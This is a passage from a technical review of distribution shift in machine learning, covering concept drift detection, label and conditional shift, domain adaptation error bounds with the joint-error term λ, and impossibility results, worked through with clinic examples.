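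Multi-task learning relies on such a relation by training on several tasks at once, in the hope that they share useful features or parameters. Pan and Yang treat it as closely related to inductive transfer, which they say "has been studied in many research works". *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives a clinical example. It trains one model on old patient records and another on new ones, then fits a logistic regression that combines their predictions. If the old relation still holds, the combination can rely on the larger store of old data, and if it has changed, the new outcomes can shift the weight towards the newer model. This is research on changed P(Y|X), but a search for "unsupervised domain adaptation" would not find it.

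### Concept drift and labels that arrive later

The largest body of work on concept shift concerns data streams, where examples arrive one after another and the model must keep predicting. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) traces concept shift to a 1996 article by Widmer and Kubat, four years before Shimodaira coined "covariate shift". Guo and colleagues mention a review of 130 publications on concept shift over time.

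*A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) tries to connect research on concept drift with domain adaptation. Its table of surveys published between 2018 and 2023 lists 15 on domain shift and 13 on concept drift, and none appears under both headings. The two groups of researchers also use separate benchmarks. Those studying domain shift usually compare two fixed batches of data, often images, text or speech, while those studying concept drift more often work with tables of measurements ordered in time.

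Concept shift is easier to study in data streams because the true label often becomes known without anyone annotating the data. Two of the standard datasets in Li and colleagues' review are used to predict whether it will rain and whether the price of electricity will rise or fall. In both cases the outcome is known soon afterwards, so researchers can count the model's mistakes.

The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, is a simple way to use those mistakes. Each time a true label arrives, the method notes whether the prediction was wrong. After i labelled examples it calculates the error rate p and the standard deviation of that rate,

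s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

The method also keeps the values p_min and s_min from when p + s was lowest. While the data are stable, p should fall or stay level as the model learns, and s shrinks as examples accumulate. When p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, the method raises a warning and starts storing new examples. If p + s then reaches p_min + 3s_min, it declares a drift, trains a new model on the stored examples and restarts the count. If the error falls back below the warning level first, it discards the stored examples.

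At the clinic from the first section, the most accurate classifier predicts "healthy" for everybody, because even a patient with the symptom has only a 31% chance of being sick. It is wrong about the 10% of patients who are sick, so after 1,000 patients, p is 0.10 and s is about 0.0095. If p + s has never been lower, the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128.

Now the doctors widen the definition, and 19% of patients count as sick. If the model makes mistakes at exactly that rate, the method gives a warning after about 120 more patients and declares a drift after about 275. The 155 patients in between include about 40 with the symptom, of whom about 26 are sick under the new definition. A model trained on these patients will predict "sick" for anyone with the symptom, which cuts the error from 19% to 11%. The share of patients with the symptom was 26% throughout, so a detector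 that monitored only the inputs would have missed the change.

The method responds to errors, though, and the error rate doesn't show which type of shift has occurred. If the clinic becomes the referral unit, where half the patients have the symptom, the same classifier's error rises to 17%. That is enough to trigger the alarm, but P(Y|X) has not changed and retraining would produce the same classifier. With the new strain, P(Y|X) does change. The chance that a patient with the symptom is sick falls from 31% to 22%, but "healthy" remains the best prediction and the error stays at 10%, so there is no alarm. That hardly matters if the clinic only needs a yes or no, but a doctor who relies on the 31% will overestimate the risk.

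The method also works less well when labels take a long time to arrive. If a diagnosis takes three months to confirm, the first mistakes under the new definition are discovered three months late. Success on past data also doesn't guarantee success in use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, calls dataset shift and drift over time "a particularly well-developed subtheme", but reports that the evidence for strategies such as automated retraining comes largely from retrospective, simulated or synthetic data.

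This field is larger than the body of work on concept shift proper, because researchers often use "concept drift" for any change over time. Another dataset in Li and colleagues' list consists of images of ten buildings by the Rialto Bridge in Venice, taken over 20 consecutive days of changing weather and light. The task is to identify the building in each image. Weather and light don't change the correct answer, so a method that does well has handled changes in appearance rather than a change in the labelling rule.

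### Changes caused by a hidden variable

Causal inference, the study of identifying causes and effects from data, offers a way to handle some changes in P(Y|X) without target labels. It starts from the possibility that the relation between X and Y only seems to have changed because the model is missing a variable.

Suppose that at each of two clinics, 10% of vaccinated patients with a symptom have the disease, compared with 60% of unvaccinated patients with the symptom. At the first clinic, 80% of patients with the symptom are vaccinated, so the chance of disease given the symptom is 0.8 · 10% + 0.2 · 60% = 20%. At the second, only 30% are vaccinated, so the chance is 0.3 · 10% + 0.7 · 60% = 45%. For a model that uses only the symptom, this is a large concept shift. If the records include vaccination, the researcher can add it to the inputs X, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift.

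Often nobody recorded the missing variable. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes distribution shift to confounding, in which an unobserved variable influences both the inputs and the labels. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) handles changes in the proportions of hidden groups by using proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about the hidden variable. A patient's age and past use of health services might serve as proxies for vaccination.

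This approach replaces target labels with the assumptions that the relation is stable within each hidden group and that the proxies are informative enough to separate the groups. It also needs the source to contain the groups found in the target. It therefore cannot handle the wider definition of the disease, even if the definition in force is treated as a hidden variable, because every source record was made under the old definition. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* presents causal methods as the response to concept shift, where it says conventional adaptation cannot guarantee generalisation, but these methods can help only with changes that leave some deeper relation intact.

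### How far the claim of neglect holds

For label shift, the claim is out of date. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call label shift and covariate shift the two most popular assumptions in the literature. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), however, says that label shift "receives surprisingly little attention" in work on domain shift. Liu and colleagues also consider it under-investigated, but even they cite several methods from 2018 and 2019 that handle it without target labels. The remaining gap is in predicting quantities, since *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) finds that machine-learning work on label shift is mainly limited to classification.

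A separate field, quantification, also studies label shift, usually under the name "prior probability shift". It aims to estimate how common each class is in a new dataset, such as the share of this month's reviews that are negative, without necessarily classifying each review correctly. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) leaves out the case where the proportions stay the same, because one could then report the proportions in the training data. Quantification research has addressed concept shift much less. In 2023, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* reported no known quantification method designed for it.

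Researchers have also given conditional shift considerable attention, some of it under the wrong name. Liu and colleagues count it among the shifts that "numerous works" address and consider it more realistic than covariate shift alone, because each class can change in its own way. At night, for example, some street lamps glitter while others are dim. The digital pathology project mentioned above describes its topic as covariate shift, but notes that research under that name no longer requires P(Y|X) to stay the same. It includes cases in which the process that generates the features has different noise in each domain, which can be conditional shift in the terms used here. Researchers have paid less attention to conditional shift combined with label shift, since the label-shift methods that Liu and colleagues cite assume that P(X|Y) is fixed.

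Concept shift is well studied where target labels exist, whether a few at the start, as in inductive transfer, or a steady supply, as in data streams. Without target labels, the claim that it is neglected is largely correct. Part of the reason is that, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* points out, no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Methods therefore have to assume limits on the change, and those limits may exclude the case of interest. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, which examines how far a treatment's effect may differ in a new study, rejects existing methods for combined covariate and concept shift because they often assume that certain statistics from the source still hold in the target. Those statistics include the kind of quantity the paper's analysis is meant to test.

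## What does domain adaptation theory assume about the labelling function?

Covariate shift assumes that the relation between inputs and labels does not change between the source and target domains. The best-known learning bounds allow some change, but they account for it with a term that nobody can measure without target labels, and researchers have usually assumed that this term is small.

The bounds represent the relation between inputs and labels with a labelling function f, where f(x) is the probability that the input x has the label 1. If every input has a single correct label, f(x) is always 0 or 1.

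### One rule for both domains

In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues bounded the target error of a classifier trained on source data. They define a domain as a distribution over inputs and assume one labelling function "common to both domains". Only the input distribution can differ, which is covariate shift, and they relate their theory to Sugiyama's research on it. Their motivating example is a spam filter trained on one group's mail and used by someone new. The new user receives different mail, but they assume that people generally agree on what counts as spam.

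A shared rule was not enough for the bound, so they added a second assumption. The learner picks a classifier from a hypothesis class H, such as all linear classifiers, and at least one hypothesis in H has to do well on both domains. The joint error λ measures how well:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the errors of h on source and target.

Ordinary learning theory doesn't need this assumption, because if no hypothesis in H fits the labelling function, the training error is high and the learner can see the problem. In domain adaptation, the labelling function can match a hypothesis perfectly on the source and be far from every hypothesis on the target. Suppose that patients are ill if their temperature is below 35°C or above 38°C, and that every hypothesis in H has the form "ill above t degrees". Source patients' temperatures are spread evenly from 36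 to 40, so t = 38 makes no mistakes. Target patients' temperatures are spread evenly from 33 to 37, and every choice of t gets at least half of these patients wrong. The labelling function is the same in both domains, but λ is ½. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that such functions exist, but believe that they do not occur in realistic problems when H is rich enough. In this example, a class with two thresholds would reduce λ to 0.

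The assumption of a shared rule can also fail when a model works with features instead of raw inputs. A representation turns each input x into features z, and the labelling function for z is the average of f(x) over the inputs with those features. This average depends on how common each input is in the domain. In the previous section's vaccination example, the two clinics share a rule, but if the representation drops vaccination, the chance of disease given the symptom is 20% at one clinic and 45% at the other. The 2006 paper nevertheless uses a single labelling function for the features.

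### A separate rule for each domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave each domain its own labelling function, f_S and f_T. They list this as one of two main differences from research on covariate shift. Their first theorem contains the disagreement between the two functions as an explicit term:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(S,T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

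Here d₁ is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any one set of inputs, and E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. The proof goes from source error to target error in two steps. Replacing f_S with f_T on the source inputs changes the error by at most E_S|f_S − f_T|. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs, while keeping f_T, then changes it by at most d₁. Reversing the steps gives E_T|f_S − f_T| instead of E_S|f_S − f_T|, and the bound uses the smaller of these two averages.

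They expected the labelling functions to differ little in practice, so they concentrated on the divergence. Nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences between the domains that make no difference to any classifier in H. Their main bound replaces it:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + λ

The HΔH-divergence compares how often pairs of hypotheses disagree in the two domains. If ε_S(h,h′) is the probability that h and h′ give different labels to a source input, and ε_T(h,h′) is the same for a target input, then

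d_HΔH(S,T) = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of |ε_S(h,h′) − ε_T(h,h′)|

It ranges from 0 to 2. The derivation compares h with the hypothesis h* that attains the minimum in λ, and has three steps. First, if h mislabels a target input, then either h* also mislabels it or the two hypotheses disagree about it:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h,h*)

Second, by the definition of the divergence, no pair of hypotheses can disagree much more often on the target than on the source:

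ε_T(h,h*) ≤ ε_S(h,h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T)

Third, if h and h* disagree about a source input, at least one of them mislabels it:

ε_S(h,h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*)

Substituting the third line into the second and the second into the first leaves ε_S(h), half the divergence, and ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), which is λ.

None of the steps compares f_S with f_T. The 2006 proof uses the same steps, so it didn't need a shared labelling function either. (It did need one correction, because its divergence covers only the sets that single hypotheses pick out, while the second step requires the sets on which two hypotheses disagree.) The labelling functions affect the bound only through the source error and λ, and a change in f_T can affect only λ.

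In an extreme case, two hospitals have identical patients, but the first records illness as 1 and the second records it as 0. The two sets of scans have the same distribution, so comparing them would reveal no difference, and the divergence is 0. Any hypothesis that is right about a patient at one hospital is wrong about the same patient at the other, so ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1 for every h, and λ is 1. A classifier with no errors at the first hospital is wrong about every patient at the second, so its target error is 1, the most that the bound allows.

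### Why the divergence drew the algorithms

Estimating the divergence takes no labels from either domain. The learner mixes equal numbers of source and target inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart, much as in the classifier method for importance weights. If e is the lowest error rate that any classifier in H achieves on this task, the estimate is

d = 2(1 − 2e)

If the classifier does no better than chance, its error e is ½ and the divergence is 0. If it separates the domains perfectly, the divergence is 2. Strictly, the bound requires a search over pairs of hypotheses, and even finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable. Ben-David and colleagues therefore use an ordinary linear classifier in their 2010 experiments. They note that this gives a lower bound on the divergence, though their theorem needs an upper bound.

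The 2006 experiments show why the approach was attractive. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 100 tagged sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three representations of the words and used a million words of unlabelled text to estimate the divergence.

| Representation | Training loss on the source | Estimated divergence | Error on the target |
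|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes each word by how often it occurs with features common in both domains. It had the lowest target error and kept the training loss and the divergence low. The random projection made the domains almost as hard to tell apart, but it discarded information that the tagger needed. Ben-David and colleagues concluded that future methods could learn a representation by directly minimising source error and divergence together. The comparison only modestly supports this, since the best representation cut the divergence by 88% but the target error by less than four percentage points.

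Feature alignment follows this plan. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, call the bound the foundation of many such methods. In domain-adversarial training, for example, one neural network learns features, and a second is trained to predict from them whether an input came from the source or the target. The first network learns to make the second fail. The training objective includes the first two terms of the bound but not λ.

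This omission is hard to avoid. In *Lecture 2*, on divergence-based bounds, Feng and Tian (2024) say that estimating the divergence takes only unlabelled data, which are usually easy to get, whereas estimating λ takes labelled data. Ben-David and colleagues had already written in 2010 that they could not in general assume any relationship between f_S and f_T, so estimating λ requires the target error of h*. Anyone with enough target labels to estimate that error accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

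In their experiments, they treat λ as negligible and ignore it. The task was to classify Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as positive or negative. They argue that one classifier could probably serve all five by giving positive words large positive weights and negative words large negative weights. This is plausible for product reviews, but they report no estimate of λ, although they had 1,600 labelled reviews of each product type. The argument is also specific to this task, and does not carry over to diagnosing a disease whose definition differs between hospitals.

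Even when some target labels are available, the size of λ affects whether the learner should keep using source data. Ben-David and colleagues also study training on a weighted mixture of source and target examples. According to their bound, the learner should discard the source data once the number of labelled target examples reaches d/A². Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the hypothesis class is, and A combines the divergence with λ. With values close to those in the review experiments, d = 1,601 and A = 0.715 (which leaves λ out), the limit is about 3,130 target examples. If λ were 0.285, A would be 1 and the limit would fall to 1,601, so a learner who assumed that λ was 0 would keep using source data for too long.

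### A small λ is not covariate shift

The temperature example satisfied covariate shift with λ = ½, so covariate shift does not guarantee a small λ. A small λ does not imply covariate shift either. Suppose two hospitals diagnose every patient the same way except for one borderline group, which makes up 1% of patients at the second hospital. A classifier that reproduces the first hospital's diagnoses has a source error of 0 and a target error of at most 1%, so λ is at most 0.01. But P(Y|X) differs between the hospitals for that group, so covariate shift does not hold. If the first hospital sees many more borderline patients, the two hospitals' diagnostic rules may disagree about a large share of its patients.

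Feng and Tian label the terms of each bound to show the difference. In the first, they label the disagreement between labelling functions "posterior drift" (their name for a change in the labelling function) and the divergence "covariate shift". In their version of the second, an error term replaces the disagreement, and they label it "posterior drift + covariate shift". They consider the second bound sharper in its pure covariate shift term but harder to interpret because of the mixed term.

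Unlabelled data cannot show which assumption holds, and neither is enough on its own to make adaptation work. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines what adaptation requires us to assume about how the source and target distributions are related.

### Replacing λ with the disagreement

Zhao and colleagues criticise λ because it is usually intractable to compute and depends on the choice of H, as well as on the problem itself. They propose

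ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_H̃(S,T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

where H̃ is a set of functions that mark where two hypotheses differ by more than some threshold. For yes-or-no classifiers, d_H̃ is the same as half the HΔH-divergence. The last term comes from the first theorem of 2010. The new bound combines it with a divergence that a learner can estimate.

Under covariate shift, f_S equals f_T, so the last term is zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small source error and matching input distributions are then sufficient for success, but that in general the labelling functions must also be close. They use this to explain how feature alignment can fail, since a representation that matches the input distributions may increase the difference between the labelling functions.

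The theorem is stated for any class H, but it does not hold for every class. Suppose that a symptom always means illness, and that nobody in the source has it but everybody in the target does. Let H contain only "everyone is healthy" and "everyone is ill". "Everyone is healthy" has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The two hypotheses disagree about every patient in both domains, so the divergence is 0. The labelling function is the same in both domains, so the term for the change in labelling is also 0, and the theorem would guarantee a target error of 0. The older bound still holds, because λ is 1.

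The theorem holds if both labelling functions belong to H. In that case, f_S is a hypothesis with a source error of 0 and a target error of E_T|f_S − f_T|. The same argument applies to f_T, so λ can't be larger than the term that replaces it. For binary classifiers, the new bound is then never tighter than the old one. The new bound can be tighter when labels are noisy and no classifier in H could be right every time.

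The clinic from the first section is such a case. Let H contain the four classifiers that use only the symptom. The best one for the source is again the one that predicts "healthy" for everybody. The table gives the terms of both bounds when the clinic uses this classifier after each change. (The theorem holds here because H contains every yes-or-no rule based on the symptom.)

| Change | Half the divergence | λ | Disagreement | Bound with λ | Bound with disagreement | Actual target error |
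|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Referral by symptom (covariate shift) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Outbreak (label shift) | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| New strain (conditional shift) | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Wider definition (concept shift) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Even when nothing changes between the domains, λ is 0.20, because the best classifier misclassifies about 10% of patients in each. The bound is then three times the true error, a weakness that Feng and Tian also derive for the case without shift. λ is nearly the same for the referral unit, where the labelling function is fixed, as for the wider definition, where only the labelling function changes. For the new strain, λ is exactly the same as with no change. Even someone with the labels needed to estimate λ would therefore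 learn little from it about whether the labelling function had changed.

The disagreement is much more informative. It is 0 when the rule stays fixed and positive in the other three cases. For the wider definition, it accounts for the entire rise in error. However, it depends on f_T, so estimating it also requires target labels.

### Inputs that only one domain contains

Even with target labels, the disagreement between the two labelling functions cannot always be measured. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that it is undefined when the supports of the two domains do not match. E_T|f_S − f_T| requires the value of the source's labelling function at target inputs. If the source never produces some of those inputs, neither its distribution nor any amount of source data constrains f_S there.

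An example from Zhao and colleagues has this problem. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with the label 0 up to −½ and 1 above it. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 3/2 and 0 from there on. They extend each rule along the whole line and calculate a disagreement of ½. But a single rule, which gives the label 1 between −½ and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere, fits both domains perfectly. If f_S and f_T are both this rule, the disagreement is 0, and no data from either domain could show which answer is right. Ben-David's complaint that covariate shift is "practically vacuous" without restrictions on the labelling function also depends on being free to choose any labels outside a domain's inputs.

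To avoid the problem, Chen and Xia compare labels at source and target inputs that are close together, even if they are not identical. They choose the pairs by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another when the cost of moving probability is the distance it travels. The resulting plan, or coupling, matches source inputs to target inputs. An extra penalty with weight β spreads out the matches and ensures that there is only one best plan. The cost of the plan (including the penalty) is their measure of covariate shift, S_Cov. Their measure of concept shift is the average difference between the label distributions of matched inputs:

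S_Cpt = average over matched pairs (x_S, x_T) of W₁(P_S(Y|x_S), P_T(Y|x_T))

W₁ is the transport distance between two distributions. For labels 0 and 1, it is the difference in the probability of a 1. The new bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h L′ S_Cov + L S_Cpt

L_h limits how fast the model's output can change as the input changes. L and L′ limit how fast the loss can change with the label and with the prediction. The bound contains no λ and applies to regression, multiclass classification and noisy labels. Of the nine earlier bounds that Chen and Xia compare, seven have a joint-error term, including one published in 2025.

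S_Cpt equals the older disagreement when the input distributions are identical, each input has one correct label, and β is 0. Otherwise it can be positive even when the labelling function has not changed. In the earlier example with y = x², the probability of x = 1 falls from 0.9 in the source to 0.1 in the target. With β = 0, the optimal plan moves 0.8 of the probability from x = 1 to x = 2. The labels at those points are 1 and 4, so S_Cpt is 0.8 · 3 = 2.4. The measure of concept shift is therefore large under pure covariate shift. S_Cpt is a valid term in a bound on the error, but a positive value is not evidence that the labelling function has changed.

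### Estimating the new measure

To estimate S_Cpt, Chen and Xia compute the transport plan between a source sample and a target sample, then average the difference between the labels of matched examples. When inputs have many features, two samples from the same distribution can look far apart, which biases the estimate of S_Cov. To correct this, they split each sample in half, measure the distance between the halves, and use it to remove the part of the source–target distance due to sampling.

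Chen and Xia tested the method on three real tasks. The first used data from a competition to predict the temperatures at which mutated enzymes lose stability, with 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on the 60 families with the lowest pretraining error and treated each of the other 120 as a separate target. The estimated bounds mostly lay just above the measured test errors. Chen and Xia conclude that a large concept shift between families caused the competition's entrants to fail. The estimates show that matched mutations from different families often have different labels, but because S_Cpt can be large under pure covariate shift, they do not show that the same input would need a different prediction in another family.

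The other two tasks used images. ColoredMNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits whose colours vary between domains, and PACS has 9,991 pictures of objects in different styles. Chen and Xia trained networks with and without two feature alignment methods and computed the bound at regular intervals during training. On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the test error closely, and both tended to be lower with alignment. On PACS, the bound was looser, but it moved in the same direction as the error within each training run. Changing β made little difference to the estimates. On one ColoredMNIST domain, raising it from 0.001 to 0.2 changed the estimated concept shift from 1.446 to 1.490.

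The experimenters could compare the new bound with Zhao and colleagues' bound only on synthetic data, where both labelling functions were known at every input. The new bound became the tighter of the two as the shifts grew. This supports the method for large shifts, though the test used simple logistic models and ten input variables.

Noisy labels cause the estimator to overstate concept shift, because two examples with the same input can have different labels by chance. In a test with 10,000 examples per domain and a true shift of 1.0, the estimate was too high by 0.004 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, by 0.14 at 0.5, and by 0.49 at 1.0. Chen and Xia prove that this excess is zero when each input has one correct label and limited by the noise otherwise. Even so, with a small β and large samples, the clinic's estimate would be about 0.15 if nothing had changed and 0.18 after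 the wider definition, although the true values are 0 and 0.09.

The estimator requires labelled samples from both domains and a meaningful way to measure distances between inputs. Its guarantee also assumes that label probabilities change gradually as the input changes. Computing the bound requires the constants L, L′ and L_h, and L_h is difficult to determine for large networks. In the image experiments, Chen and Xia therefore treated the network's features as the inputs and its final layer as the model. Because the method needs target labels, it can only diagnose a shift after they have arrived, when the learner can also measure the target error directly. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner can estimate neither S_Cpt nor λ.

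## Why can unlabelled target data not reveal a changed labelling rule?

No estimator, however good, can remove the need for target labels, because two targets can have exactly the same inputs and different labels.

### Two targets with the same inputs

Suppose that a learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and that two targets are possible. Both have the same P(X), and every input has one correct label, but each label in the second target is the opposite of the label in the first. The unlabelled sample looks the same in both cases, so any algorithm that receives it returns the same classifier h. For each input, h is right on one target and wrong on the other. Averaging over the inputs gives

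ε₁(h) + ε₂(h) = 1

so at least one of the two errors is ½ or more. More data do not help, because the equation holds for every classifier that the algorithm could return. Tossing a coin for each input gives an expected error of ½ on both targets, so in the worst case no algorithm does better than the coin.

*Dive into Deep Learning*'s chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the photographs stay the same. A classifier trained on the old labels is then wrong about every picture, but nobody could detect the swap from the pictures alone. The chapter concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how source and target are related.

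A learner could reasonably rule out a complete reversal, but smaller changes cause the same difficulty. If the two possible targets differ only on a fraction *a* of the inputs, any classifier's errors on the two targets sum to at least *a*, so one of them is at least *a*/2. For example, if a hospital may or may not have reversed its diagnosis for a borderline group of 10% of patients, any classifier has an error of at least 5% in one of the two cases.

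When labels are noisy, the argument applies to their probabilities. At the clinic from the first section, 26% of patients have the symptom both before and after doctors widen the definition of the disease. A patient with the symptom has a 31% chance of being sick under the old definition and a 65% chance under the new one, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 17 percentage points in one of the cases. The best classifier also changes, from predicting "healthy" for everybody to predicting "sick" for patients with the symptom.

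### What each assumption makes identifiable

The learner can decide between the two targets only by making an assumption about the shift that rules one of them out in advance. The table shows what unlimited labelled source data and unlabelled target data would determine under such an assumption.

| Assumption | What the data identify | What follows for P(Y\|X) in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The density ratio P_T(x)/P_S(x), where the source has support | Equal to the source's P(Y\|X), but unknown outside the source's support |
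| Label shift | The new class proportions, if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent | Known from the reweighting formula for label shift, within the source's support |
| Conditional shift, unrestricted | P_T(X), a mixture of unknown class distributions in known proportions | Only a range of possible values |
| Concept shift, unrestricted | P_T(X) | Nothing |

In the first row, the unlabelled data show only which inputs have become more common. The assumption itself supplies P(Y|X).

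Under label shift, the target inputs are a mixture of the source's class distributions in new proportions:

P_T(x) = Σ P_T(y) P_S(x|y)

In the outbreak, the symptom appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and half of all patients have it. If π is the share of patients who are sick, then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.5, so π is 50%. We can solve for π because the two groups have the symptom at different rates. If the rate were 20% in both groups, the overall share with the symptom would be 20% for every π. With more than two classes, the class distributions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. If the symptoms of flu were an even mixture of those of two other diseases, ten extra cases of flu would look the same as five extra cases of each of the other two.

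Unrestricted conditional shift leaves too many unknowns. Suppose the clinic knows that 10% of its patients are still sick and sees that 23% have the symptom, as with the new strain. If a is the share of sick patients with the symptom and b is the share of healthy patients with it, then 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.23, which is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, a = 50% and b = 20%, satisfy it, but so do 0% and about 26%, or 100% and about 14%. The chance that a patient with the symptom is sick could therefore be anything from 0% to about 43%.

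The learner's assumption can also affect its estimate more than the data do. When half of the clinic's patients have the symptom, a learner that assumes label shift will estimate that 80% of those with the symptom are sick, while one that assumes covariate shift will estimate 31%.

### Covariate shift is not enough either

The covariate shift assumption does not constrain target labels where the source has no inputs. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues use this gap in their 2010 impossibility paper to show that the assumption does not guarantee successful adaptation, even when combined with either of two other assumptions.

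Their first construction interleaves the source and target inputs. In one version, the source inputs are 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, and the target inputs are 0.00, 0.02 and so on up to 0.98, all equally likely within their domain. Every source label is 0. The target labels are either all 0 or all 1. No input occurs in both domains, so in either case a single labelling function can produce the labels in both domains, and covariate shift holds.

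The hypotheses are thresholds, which predict 1 below some point t and 0 otherwise. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost as many source inputs as target inputs (the numbers differ by at most one out of 50), so half the HΔH-divergence, the amount that enters the bound, is 0.02. The domains are nearly indistinguishable by this measure, but the learner's errors on the two possible targets still sum to 1. Covariate shift and a small divergence together therefore do not guarantee a low target error. The guarantee also requires a small joint error λ, which is 0 if the target labels are all 0 and 0.98 if they are all 1.

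The second construction shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not sufficient either. The source inputs now cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Their labels are 1 up to 0.85, 0 from 0.85 to 0.95, and 1 again above 0.95. The target inputs all lie above 0.95, interleaved with source inputs, and their labels are again all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, the threshold t = 1 labels the whole target correctly and mislabels 10% of the source. If they are all 0, t = 0.85 labels the whole target correctly and mislabels 5% of the source. Either way λ is at most 0.10, so the learner can be sure that a good threshold exists, but it cannot tell whether that threshold is 1 or 0.85.

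Weighting the source examples to resemble the target can help or hurt here, depending on the target labels. The domains share no inputs, so exact importance weights do not exist, and the method instead matches the share of examples in each interval. Ordinary training chooses t = 0.85, the best threshold for the source. With weighting, almost all the weight goes to source examples above 0.95, which all have the label 1, so weighted training chooses t = 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

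If the source error is low, a small divergence and a small λ together guarantee a low target error, by the bound in the previous section. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant", because it cannot replace either of these conditions and adds nothing when both hold. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) repeat this conclusion in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, but add that the situation may be very different when the learner has some target labels.

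### How much overlap helps

Interleaved points look contrived, and the obvious response is to require the source to contain every input in the target. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues reply that giving each missing input a very small probability in the source would not change the outcome. This is true for samples of realistic size. If the source produced one of these inputs once in every 10,000 examples, a learner with 1,000 examples would have a 90% chance of seeing none. With enough source data, the learner would eventually see their labels, so overlap makes the problem solvable if the sample is large enough.

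The useful measure of overlap is the weight ratio C, the smallest value of P_S(x)/P_T(x) over the target inputs. If C is ½, every target input is at least half as common in the source. Under covariate shift with one correct label per input, a classifier's mistakes can then be at most twice as common in the target, or in general

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) / C

A learner that can bring its source error close to 0 therefore succeeds on the target without any target data. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) points out that the result may become meaningless when the source error cannot get that low. For example, with a source error of 10% and a C of 0.1, the bound is 100%.

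Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, ask how much data a learner needs when the source error is not low but almost everything else is favourable. The labelling function is the same in both domains and C is at least ½. The hypothesis class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and one of these is perfect on the target. The HΔH-divergence is 0. A single target label would settle the matter. Without one, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ (where ε + δ is below ½) if the number of source and target examples together is less than

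√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

where |X| is the number of possible inputs.

A simple case that meets these conditions shows where the square root comes from. Let the source be uniform over all inputs, with a random half labelled 1 and the rest labelled 0. The target is uniform over one of these halves. To find out which half, the learner needs a target input that also occurs in the labelled source sample. Without one, it has practically no information about the target labels. With s source examples and t target examples, the expected number of matches is st/|X|, so the learner needs around √|X| examples from each distribution. A group of 23 people is likely to include a shared birthday for the same reason.

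For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, |X| is 2¹⁰⁰. With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 870 trillion examples. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) concludes that reweighting in general requires unrealistically large samples.

Ben-David and Urner also show that, in some settings, a learner can nearly match the lower bound using mostly unlabelled target examples, which cost less than labelled ones. In the simple case, a learner with 20 labelled source examples and a huge target sample only has to check which of the 20 also occur in the target.

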